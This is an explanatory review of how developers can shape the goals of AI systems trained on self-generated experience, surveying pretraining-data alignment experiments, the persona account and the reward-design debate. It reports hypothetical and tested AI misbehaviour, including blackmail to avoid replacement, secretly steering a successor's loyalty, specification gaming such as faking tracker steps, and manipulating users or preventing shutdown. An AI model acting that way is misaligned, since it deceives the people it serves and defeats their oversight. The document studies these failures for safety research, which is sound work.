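# Controlling the goals of AI systems that learn without curated human data

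## Learning with and without human-selected data

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It learns by predicting human text, and the companies that build these models influence their behaviour partly by choosing that text. Other AI systems learn from experience they produce themselves. A program may play games against copies of itself, a training process may generate new tasks for an agent as the agent improves, or simulated organisms may compete and reproduce. People write few or none of the examples these systems learn from, and nobody reviews the examples before training begins.

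If developers shape a model's goals by selecting the text it trains on, a system trained without selected text may end up with goals they did not choose and cannot easily change. But developers still write the rewards, build the simulated worlds, decide which candidates survive and pick the starting network, and any of these may influence goals more strongly than text does. The evidence on how much control each one gives is uneven.

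### How developers choose data for a language model

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, by far the largest, the network processes trillions of words and adjusts its weights to predict what comes next. Most of the text comes from the public web, with books, scientific papers and code added. Developers choose the sources, remove duplicates and spam, filter out material they consider harmful, and set how often each kind of text appears. No one can read a collection of this size, so they make most of these choices with automatic classifiers that score pages for quality or topic, which gives them strong but imprecise control over what the network learns.

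Midtraining is shorter than pretraining and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data, often with a larger share of mathematics, code and reference works. Developers sometimes add documents written specifically for this stage by people or another model. A few million such documents would be a tiny fraction of the pretraining data, but they can make up a noticeable share of the midtraining data.

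Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers commission example conversations for the model to imitate. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to give the kind people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another model can do some of the judging by following written principles. In a further kind of post-training, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems and is rewarded when an automatic checker accepts its answer. Developers choose the problems and the checker, but the model learns from solutions it writes itself. Current language models therefore already learn partly from their own experience, and the systems described next differ from them only in degree.

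### Experience that a system generates itself

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In self-play, copies of the system, or the same system in other roles, supply its opponents, partners or tasks. In the simplest version, two copies of a network play a game, and training makes the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. The improved network then plays against itself or its earlier versions, so its opponents improve at the same pace as it does, without anyone choosing the positions it practises on.

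*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, as its first example of such learning. Its second is AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated three-dimensional world. AdA's designers defined a space of 25 billion task variants by combining different landscapes with different games, and used a procedure that favours the tasks from which the agent stands to learn most. AdA therefore has a self-generated curriculum, meaning that the learning process, rather than a person, chooses the sequence of tasks. A third system, POET, also alters the environments. It keeps a population of agents, each with its own terrain, makes small random changes to the terrains, and periodically moves agents between them. Some of these agents eventually master terrains that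 agents fail to master when trained on them directly.

Artificial life is the study of simulated populations that reproduce, vary and undergo selection. Some of these simulations have no task or score. An organism reproduces if it meets a minimal condition, such as gathering enough energy. In 2014, Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions for evolution that keeps producing new forms indefinitely, and the first is a minimal criterion of this sort.

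Learning that can continue indefinitely is usually called open-ended, and Hughes and colleagues define the term precisely. In their definition, an observer watches the things a system produces in sequence and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, every later product is eventually followed by one that the observer predicts even less well. They are learnable if studying a longer stretch of the history always improves the observer's predictions of later products.

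A television can illustrate both conditions. When it shows random static, a viewer can gradually learn the statistical pattern, after which nothing about the static is novel. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated channels at random, every switch is a surprise, but the sequence is not learnable because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, because an observer who had learned the patterns in that collection would no longer be surprised. They grant that regular retraining on new data complicates this conclusion.

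This definition does not include goals, so an open-ended system could be benign or dangerous. The definition is still relevant to control because novelty makes it hard for developers to foresee what a system will produce, while learnability lets them at least follow what it has produced so far. Hughes and colleagues observe that once a system's products become too complex for people to understand, informed oversight fails and the system is no longer open-ended for human observers.

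### Three meanings of "without human data"

People use this phrase for systems that differ greatly in how much a human being has decided.

In the most literal sense, learning without curated human data means learning with no human examples and no stated objective. Artificial life simulations that don't score their organisms are one example. Developers still have to write the simulated physics, the mechanism by which organisms copy themselves and the limits on resources, but they don't specify what the organisms should achieve. A developer who dislikes the resulting behaviour therefore has no objective to correct and can only change the simulated world and run it again.

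More often the phrase means that there are no human examples, although people have written the rules, the simulator and the reward. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players. Its successor AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go "from nothing but the rules", as Stanciuc puts it in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). Those rules define which moves are legal and, more importantly for the question of goals, what counts as winning, so AlphaZero's reward came entirely from people.

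The phrase now also covers language models that pretrain on human text and then train on tasks they write themselves. For example, the 2025 method Absolute Zero has a model set itself programming problems. The "zero" refers only to this last stage of training. By then the model has already learned from human writing, which includes many descriptions of how people and fictional machines behave, both well and badly.

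Evidence about one of these kinds of system may be a poor guide to another. A chess program that reliably plays to win shows that a clear reward can determine a system's goal in a closed game. It is weak evidence of what will emerge in a simulation with no reward, or in a model whose behavior comes largely from pretraining.

### The means of control

Developers have five means of influencing which goals a system acquires. They take different forms depending on where the system's experience comes from.

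| Means of control | In a curated language model | In a system that generates its own experience |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Selecting, filtering, weighting and writing text | Little to select in advance; developers may filter experience as it arrives |
| Reward | Human preferences, written principles, automatic checkers | Winning, completing a task, or a built-in reward for novelty; absent in some artificial life |
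| Environment and curriculum | The prompts and problems of post-training | The rules of the game or simulator, the range of possible tasks, and the procedure that picks among them |
| Selection rule | Which trained versions to keep and release | Which agents, organisms or programs survive and leave copies |
| Starting weights | The result of the previous training stage | Random numbers, or a pretrained language model |

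Reward and selection both favour some behaviours over others, but they act differently. A reward adjusts the weights of a single learner, often many thousands of times, while a selection rule determines only which candidates continue, without changing them. In many evolutionary systems, agents learn from reward during their lifetimes and a separate selection rule determines which of them reproduce.

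Some evidence already indicates that environments constrain what such systems learn. AdA's behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of its task space and the size of its network. They expect POET to level off too, once its agents can cross every terrain its designers' encoding can express. In both cases, human choices made before training limit the agents' skills, but an agent with a limited range of skills can still use them in ways nobody intended.

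Reward is the most obvious way to control a system's goals without human examples, but it is not always available. Hughes and colleagues point out that open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective that a designer could modify, and that they are unpredictable by design. In their view, directing such a system towards any objective while keeping it open-ended was an unsolved problem in 2024.

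### Goals, and two ways of getting the wrong one

Researchers who study these questions often define a system's goal by its behaviour, as the outcome the system keeps pursuing when its circumstances change. This definition implies nothing about consciousness and does not require locating the goal in the network's weights. Identifying a goal does require observing the system in more than one setting, because behaviour in a single setting is usually compatible with several goals.

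Suppose a robot learns to carry parcels to a bin that always stands beside a door. As long as the bin stays there, an observer cannot tell whether the robot's goal is to get parcels into the bin or to the door. If the bin is moved across the room and the robot takes parcels to its new location, the goal is to get them into the bin. If the robot keeps leaving them by the door, its goal was to get them to the door all along.

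The same robot can illustrate two failures. In the first, the designers give the reward whenever a sensor at the mouth of the bin registers a parcel, and the robot learns to collect more reward by waving one parcel back and forth in front of the sensor. This is reward misspecification, which means that the reward given in training favours something other than what the designers wanted. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system exploits such a flaw.

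In the second failure, the reward correctly counts the parcels that are actually in the bin, and the robot earns full reward throughout training. But the bin is always by the door during training, and the robot learns to deliver parcels to the door. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on the right reward learns a different goal that earned nearly the same reward in training. Delivering to the door is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that produces almost the same behaviour as the intended one during training.

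A better sensor would fix the first failure but not the second, which needs training in rooms where the bin stands in different places. The second is also harder to notice, because the rewards look perfect until the circumstances change. Hughes and colleagues list both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization among the risks of open-ended agents, and they expect the danger to grow as agents move from narrow simulations into broader ones or into the real world.

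A self-generated curriculum affects the second failure in particular, because it chooses the training situations instead of a human designer. It might move the bin more often than a designer would think to, or never move it. Neither term strictly applies to artificial life without a stated objective, since there is no intended reward to get wrong. One can still ask whether the organisms have come to pursue some outcome, and whether the people who wrote the simulation could have predicted it.

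### Companies building such systems

Until recently these questions mattered mainly to people who studied games and simulations, but investors are now putting large sums into general-purpose systems built on the same principles. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, the London company Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest-ever seed round. Its founder, David Silver, led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The British Business Bank, owned by the UK government, contributed $20 million and describes the company's aim as "a superlearner that can discover all knowledge from its own experience".

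It is not fully clear which meaning of "without human data" applies to Ineffable. The UK government, in *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* (2026), contrasts the company's approach with training "only" on existing data, which leaves room for some human data. Kahn reports that the company is committed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to maximize a reward set by the person training it. On that description, the superlearner would resemble AlphaZero in needing a human-written reward but no human examples. But someone at Ineffable will have to decide what to reward, because "all knowledge" does not come with a definition of winning, as chess does. Neither the bank nor the government mentions safety in announcing its investment. There may also be little to examine yet, since the company had no product in June 2026, as Stanciuc noted. Three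 of the six "cofounders" it had added by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, whose matches also have a winner.

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and in 2025 he and Silver wrote an essay arguing for learning from experience. He and Khurram Javed have left the AI firm Keen Technologies to start their own company, Oak Lab, in Toronto, as The Decoder reported in *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any model to learn everything about it in advance. Oak Lab's algorithms therefore learn continuously from a stream of experience, and according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, they don't store or replay data.

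A language model's training text exists before training starts, so developers can inspect and filter it, and return to it later if the model misbehaves. An agent that keeps no data leaves no such record unless its operators save the stream separately. Its weights also keep changing while it is in use. Sutton told Sequoia Capital, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that "having a goal is a central part of the mind", but a test of such an agent's goal would describe the agent only as it was on the day of the test.

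## Experiments that change what a language model is pretrained on

If choosing text gives developers strong control over a model's values, two models whose training text differs only in a small part should behave differently, and the difference should last through later training. Testing this properly requires pretraining several models from scratch, which few research groups can afford. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models, which differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

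The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or overpower people, from film plots to technical papers on AI safety. A language model may learn from this writing that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same once its developers tell it that it is an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that a system's developers and users don't intend.

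### Four versions of the same training text

All four models have 6.9 billion weights. Each trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text, then on 50 billion more in a midtraining stage. One model received this text unfiltered. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining documents.

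The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their data. Other language models wrote these documents in genres such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, and each document describes an AI system facing a high-stakes choice. The AI misbehaves in one model's documents, while in the other model's documents it behaves well and gives its reasons for rejecting the alternative.

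To compare the results, the researchers had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published material about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would help an AI achieve almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid being shut down. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values.

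The synthetic documents cover the situations in 2,671 of these questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers produced no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
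|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment stories added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The effect of bad examples is less clear. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, and the unfiltered model was already close to that on the first set. Adding misalignment stories brought it to about half on that set and made no difference on the held-out questions. The filtered model, trained without ordinary writing about AI, did better than the unfiltered model on both sets, which is better evidence that such writing does harm.

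The held-out questions describe new situations, but the same model wrote them in the same two-option format, and all four models had practised multiple-choice questions during midtraining. The answers show which action a model predicts an AI assistant would choose. They are weaker evidence of what the model itself would do with a real opportunity to deceive someone, and researchers can't find out because models of this size don't handle long tasks well enough. Each condition also had only one training run.

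### What lasted through post-training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models in the same way, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A small part of each set concerned safety. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on alignment stories. The pretraining text therefore still affected the models' behavior after fairly standard post-training.

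Some results are harder to explain. After post-training, the model with added misalignment stories behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The model with alignment stories became slightly worse during post-training. They attribute this to safety examples that dealt with toxic or dangerous requests and rarely with deception or power-seeking.

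They also tried adding the documents only in midtraining or in a short stage after it. About 500 million synthetic tokens added this late had a larger effect on the pretrained models than ten times as much text did when spread over all of training. After post-training, spreading the text throughout had the slightly larger effect. Models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time with alignment stories throughout training and 15.2% with stories only at the very end. The stories lowered scores on general tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

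### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak and colleagues tried the same documents on a more capable reasoning model, one that writes out its working before it answers and is similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. They started with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and made three versions of it. One was trained on 230,000 alignment documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misalignment documents, and the third on neither. They then trained all three on example answers and with RL on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers. They left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

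The three versions ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues. All three scored much better than those in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were even smaller on the held-out questions.

The researchers also ran seven tests that looked less like the documents, most of them as ordinary chat. In five, the versions trained on good and bad stories scored about the same. The version trained on good stories did better in a scenario where the model has an incentive to blackmail someone who plans to replace it, but the version trained on bad stories did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On all seven tests, both versions did at least as well as the one trained without stories, so OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may help by making alignment a more prominent topic, however the stories end.

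In the last group of tests, the three versions of the model used tools over several steps. Some tests gave them a chance to break rules in secret, and others set coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

### Why the two studies came out differently

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Throughout pretraining and midtraining; late only in extra runs | After pretraining |
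| Synthetic text | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late runs, mixed with ordinary text | About 340 million tokens, with no other text |
| Later training | Example conversations and preference pairs, some about safety | Example answers and RL on checkable problems, none about safety |
| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, chat tests and tasks with tools |

The studies contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. On the one test they share, both found that the documents shift behaviour in the expected direction. OpenAI found no consistent effect in tests that Tice and colleagues did not run, including agentic tasks that were too hard for their models. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of tests, and the fall from 45% to 9% may not predict well how a model behaves in realistic work.

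The smaller number of tokens is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but the late runs by Tice and colleagues produced large effects with only 500 million. How the necessary amount grows with model size is still unknown.

Timing may matter more than those late runs imply. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short first-person comments that judge a passage by a written set of principles, and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Some models trained on the comments from the first token onwards, while others trained on the same comments only at the end of pretraining. In models with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens, early exposure reduced misaligned choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by about 19 percentage points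 more than late exposure did. In models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was about 4 points.

Late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure for making models refuse disguised harmful requests. If this pattern holds in larger models, OpenAI's late start could have weakened the effect on values in particular. Minder and colleagues did not test whether the advantage of early exposure persists after RL.

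RL is another large difference between the two designs. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how later training changes the effect of earlier text, using an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small set of 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

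The fine-tuning examples fit two goals equally well, as in the case of the parcel robot whose bin always stands beside the door. When the researchers later tested cases where the goals conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy midtrained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, then fine-tuned identically, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, so the midtraining text determined which goal the model usually followed.

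A few clear examples overturned that decision. When 164 of the 8,192 cases favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the charter-trained model followed its charter only 13% of the time. RL also weakened the effect, even though the reward favoured neither goal. In a smaller model that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents increased how often the model followed the charter by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after RL. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. These results come from one artificial task, mostly with a single run per condition, but they fit OpenAI's finding that the documents' influence faded during RL.

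In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied rewards that directly oppose what a model learned earlier. They first trained a model to follow a set of rules, using synthetic documents, example answers and RL, and then rewarded it for breaking those rules. The earlier training at best slowed the model's learning of the rewarded behaviour.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement in alignment that did last through RL. Training on documents about the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The work differs from OpenAI's in at least two ways that could matter. Its documents describe the character that later training is meant to reinforce, and that later training includes safety training.

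Documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later safety training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models can adopt different values after identical alignment training, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. If so, OpenAI's design, which had no safety training, left out the stage at which its documents would have had the most effect. Repeating the experiment with safety training included would test this. For now, the evidence favours a limited form of the premise, in which pretraining text strongly influences values that later training supports or leaves undecided, but protects much less against later training that pushes the other way.

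### Characters learned from text

In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *the persona selection model*, a proposed explanation of why stories about fictional machines should affect a real assistant. To predict the next line of a novel or an online argument, a language model needs some representation of the people involved, including their beliefs and aims. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate a wide range of characters, or personas. Post-training then makes some of them more likely than others to appear as the assistant.

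The account treats each training example as evidence about who the assistant is. If the assistant in an example gives a patient and truthful answer, characters likely to answer that way gain weight and the others lose it. This is Bayesian updating, in which a character's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability that it would have given that answer.

Suppose that after pretraining, an honest character has nine times the weight of one that behaves well only until it has a chance to deceive. If both would answer ordinary questions identically, post-training on any number of those questions will leave the ratio at nine to one. Only examples on which the two would act differently can change it. Adding good role models to the pretraining text changes the ratio before post-training begins. This would explain why the alignment stories had such a large effect, and why a few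 conflicting examples can also have one.

Some surprising experiments support the account. After researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, it also began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states. Training a model to insert security flaws into code can make it express a wish to harm people, but this effect disappears if users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. A person who inserts such flaws is probably malicious unless someone asked for them, in which case the person is just complying.

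Models' internal activity also provides evidence for this account. In models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, researchers found a pattern of activity that they could adjust to increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Anthropic's researchers caution that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, so such evidence could make the account look stronger than it is.

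Minder and colleagues tested the idea more directly by removing from post-training every example that cited certain articles of their principles. Models that had seen the comments from the start of pretraining still cited the missing articles, at about a fifth of the usual rate, while models without the comments never did. The models trained on the comments did better in moral dilemmas only when the post-training conversations matched the style of the comments. A character learned in pretraining may therefore have little influence if later training does not connect it to the assistant.

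In the comments on *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one reader questioned how much the account predicts, arguing that it could have explained the opposite result about insecure code just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed harmless after learning to write it would also have seemed to confirm the theory. An author replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate, and that the theory could not easily have explained the opposite of the result with bird names. The reader agreed that the bird names were a stronger case but still wanted predictions made in advance.

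The pretraining experiments also raise difficulties for the persona account. More stories about malign machines led to better behaviour after post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiments and on one of OpenAI's benchmarks, which should not happen if such stories simply give malign characters more weight. Both groups suggest that knowledge of bad behaviour helps later training remove it, but this doesn't follow from the persona account and has to be added to it. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values missing from pretraining. But in the trading experiment, models that had seen no charter documents fully learned the charter's demonstrated rules from fine-tuning alone, so models can learn at least some rules of conduct without first learning a character that follows them.

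Anthropic's researchers leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. They expect that much larger amounts of post-training could create goal-directed behaviour that does not come from any character in the text. However, they had not noticed persona-based explanations becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Whether models return to their pretraining

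Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attributed the influence of pretraining to a different cause, the amount of data. They call the effect elasticity, after a spring that returns to its original length when released. Their argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the less space is needed to store that text in coded form. A model has a limited capacity for compression, which it has to divide among all the data it learns from.

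They consider a large pretraining set D₁, a smaller alignment set D₂ and a very small set D₃ of further training. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two sets, let l be the size of D₃ relative to D₂, and let k be the size of D₁ relative to D₂. Their theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl).

The symbol Θ means the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. Further training worsens the model's fit to both sets, but its fit to the alignment set worsens about k times as fast. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times the size of the alignment set, a little further training would therefore damage alignment thousands of times faster than it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

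The theorem relies on an assumption about how often different texts occur in the data, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical weakness. It also describes a model fitted to all three sets at once, whereas real models are trained on them one after another. The evidence that it applies to real models therefore has to come largely from experiments.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each saved version to imitate the answers of another. Training a model to imitate an earlier version produced a lower training error than training it to imitate a later one in all 27 comparisons, although a few of the differences were tiny. In another experiment, they trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of opposite examples. The models trained on the most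 safe or positive examples deteriorated fastest and ended up worse than the others, and the decline then levelled off. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models. They concluded that the models' blackmail came mainly from gaps in their safety training, which was mostly chat and included little tool use. In unfamiliar situations, the models seemed to fall back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

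But the effect of training data does not depend only on its amount. In the late runs by Tice and colleagues, 500 million tokens near the end of training had a larger effect on the pretrained models than ten times as many tokens spread throughout. In the trading experiment, 164 examples had more effect than 190 million tokens. Further training can also weaken values learned early. When Minder and colleagues trained their models further on chemistry, alignment worsened in all of them, although those with early exposure remained better aligned than the others. Mixing in a small amount of earlier safety data reversed most of the decline, so developers who keep such data have a fairly easy way to counter this kind of drift.

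### What data screening can miss

A developer who wants to control values through text has to predict what a model will learn from each text, which is difficult even when the data has an obvious purpose. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant refuses to take unethical shortcuts, in scenarios much like those in their test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers also explained its values, although a screening program that checked only the assistant's actions would have accepted both sets of transcripts.

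The researchers then matched their best result from such scenarios using only 3 million tokens of a different kind of conversation, about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations the user, rather than the AI, faces the ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Carefully chosen text can evidently have a large effect, but its subject and the conduct it depicts don't reliably predict that effect.

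In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing bad text worked much less well than keeping all the discussion of AI and adding good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model's training data contained almost no cases of an AI facing a high-stakes choice, whereas many of the alignment stories show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it. The stories did not prevent the broad misalignment that can follow from narrow training on bad examples. Such misalignment can also arise when models learn to cheat on their tasks.

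Chen and Bruce W. (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, note that reading a flawed dataset often does not show whether it will make a model misaligned. To forecast the effect of training, they had a language model rate how strongly and how broadly a dataset pushes towards misbehaviour, then combined the rating with the usual frequency of each failure and the target model's earlier tendencies. The forecasts were well above chance, but not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Screening may be even harder when a model writes the data, because that model can pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text.

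Testing the finished model through conversation may not reveal the problem either. The charter-trained models of Baines and colleagues discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often with and without the 164 conflicting examples, and differed only when they had to choose a crew.

### Human text in every model

Every model in these experiments, including the controls, learned from human writing. The filtered model's training data excluded discussion of AI but kept more than 450 billion tokens of other web text, including descriptions of how people treat each other. The synthetic documents also came from language models that had learned from human text. The experiments compare different mixtures of such text, so they can't show which goals a system would acquire without any human text, or whether its developers would have less control over those goals.

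The persona account gives a reason to expect a difference. A network that starts from random weights and learns Go by RL has no characters to select from, and Anthropic's researchers infer that any goal-directed behaviour it acquires must come from somewhere else. Good role models would have no characters to influence in such a network. Researchers also could not measure its goals with written dilemmas, because it could not read them.

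## The argument over reward as a replacement for human data

A system with no human characters to imitate could still get its goals from reward. In the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Richard Sutton and two co-authors proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximizing a reward, because achieving even a simple goal in a complex environment takes many skills. Their hypothesis is about abilities and leaves open who chooses the reward and whether the trained agent will pursue that reward.

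Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who uses the brain as a model for future AI, answered in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) that a single reward cannot train every part of a mind. A young bird should get more reward for its singing the better it sings. But it also has to decide how long to practise instead of looking for food, and practice matters most when it sings badly, so the decision to practise should get more reward the worse it sings. Reward must not train perception at all. If a frightening encounter with a spider adjusted the whole brain to make such encounters rarer, the person might become worse at recognizing spiders. Byrnes concludes that a capable agent needs some parts that learn only by prediction.

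### From human judgement to measured results

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to the common practice of rewarding language models based on an expert's rating of an answer before anyone has acted on it. They call this prejudgement and argue that an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which depend on the consequences of the agent's actions. A language tutor could earn reward when its pupil does well in an exam, and a system that designs materials could earn it when a simulation shows greater strength.

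People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting the consequences of an action, such as how a cake tasted when they ate it. An expert who rates only the recipe is guessing at those consequences. The proposal therefore reduces the number of human examples but still involves people in the process.

As Silver and Sutton acknowledge, maximizing one fixed measurement would not produce a general assistant, because users want different things. They suggest learning the reward function instead. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output a single number as the reward. The user's request would determine which measurements the network used and how much weight each received.

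### A fitness assistant with two levels of reward

In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to improve their fitness, and the network bases the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps. Silver and Sutton give no formula, but the simplest would be a weighted sum:

r = a·H + b·S + c·N

Here H is a score for resting heart rate, S is hours of sleep, N is thousands of steps, and a, b and c are the weights. At the lower level, the agent learns the behaviour that earns the most r over time. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and the network changes the weights to raise that satisfaction. The network searches for the set of weights w that maximizes U(π(w)), where π(w) is the behaviour the agent learns under w and U measures satisfaction.

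Suppose sleep is measured in hours and daily steps in thousands, the weights on both start at 1, and heart rate stays the same. With moderate exercise, the user sleeps 7.5 hours and takes 8,000 steps a day, which scores 15.5 points. Late-night walks raise the steps to 14,000 but cut sleep to 6 hours, which scores 20 points, so the assistant learns to recommend them. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network raises the weight on sleep to 5. Moderate exercise now scores 45.5 points and late-night walks score 44, so the assistant recommends moderate exercise instead.

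A few complaints have redirected a system that learns mostly from sensor readings. In this scheme, developers decide which measurements the network can use and how it responds to feedback, but they don't select examples of good behavior or write the final reward by hand.

### The case that experience makes agents safer

Silver and Sutton claim three safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, and it could notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and stop. Second, users can correct a bad reward gradually. If an agent started turning the Earth's resources into paperclips, as in philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used everything up. Third, experiments in the physical world, such as drug trials, take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve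 itself.

They also concede that learning from experience increases some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals by itself gives people fewer chances to intervene, and a system that moves away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They compare correcting a reward to revising a person's target after that person games it, and admit that such corrections do not guarantee perfect alignment.

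The limit on speed applies only where learning needs the physical world. AlphaProof, one of the paper's own examples, is a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more in a formal proof system, without waiting for physical experiments. An agent's ability to notice distress helps only if the reward discourages the agent from causing it. The safety case therefore depends mostly on people being able to correct the reward.

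### Why Byrnes expects the scheme to fail

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn mainly by RL but expects the two-level scheme to fail. If the fitness assistant's reward counts the steps on a wearable tracker, the assistant can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and 30,000 false steps would add 30 points to the sum above. The assistant might also drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise and prevent them from switching it off.

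The upper level should catch such behaviour, since a drugged or frightened user would presumably be dissatisfied. But the system also receives satisfaction as a signal, and an agent that can threaten or manipulate the user can raise that signal without making anyone better off. Byrnes describes the scheme as a small learner that sets the weights on perhaps a hundred measurements. If every possible combination is dangerous when a powerful agent maximizes it, choosing the weights more carefully won't help. He supports this premise with examples rather than a proof, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists but claims that nobody has found one.

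Even a correct reward would not be enough to control the goals of many RL agents, because they choose what to do using a learned value function, which estimates how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. They receive the actual reward only after acting. Training keeps the estimate close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can diverge in new ones, and the agent then pursues a goal that the reward does not support.

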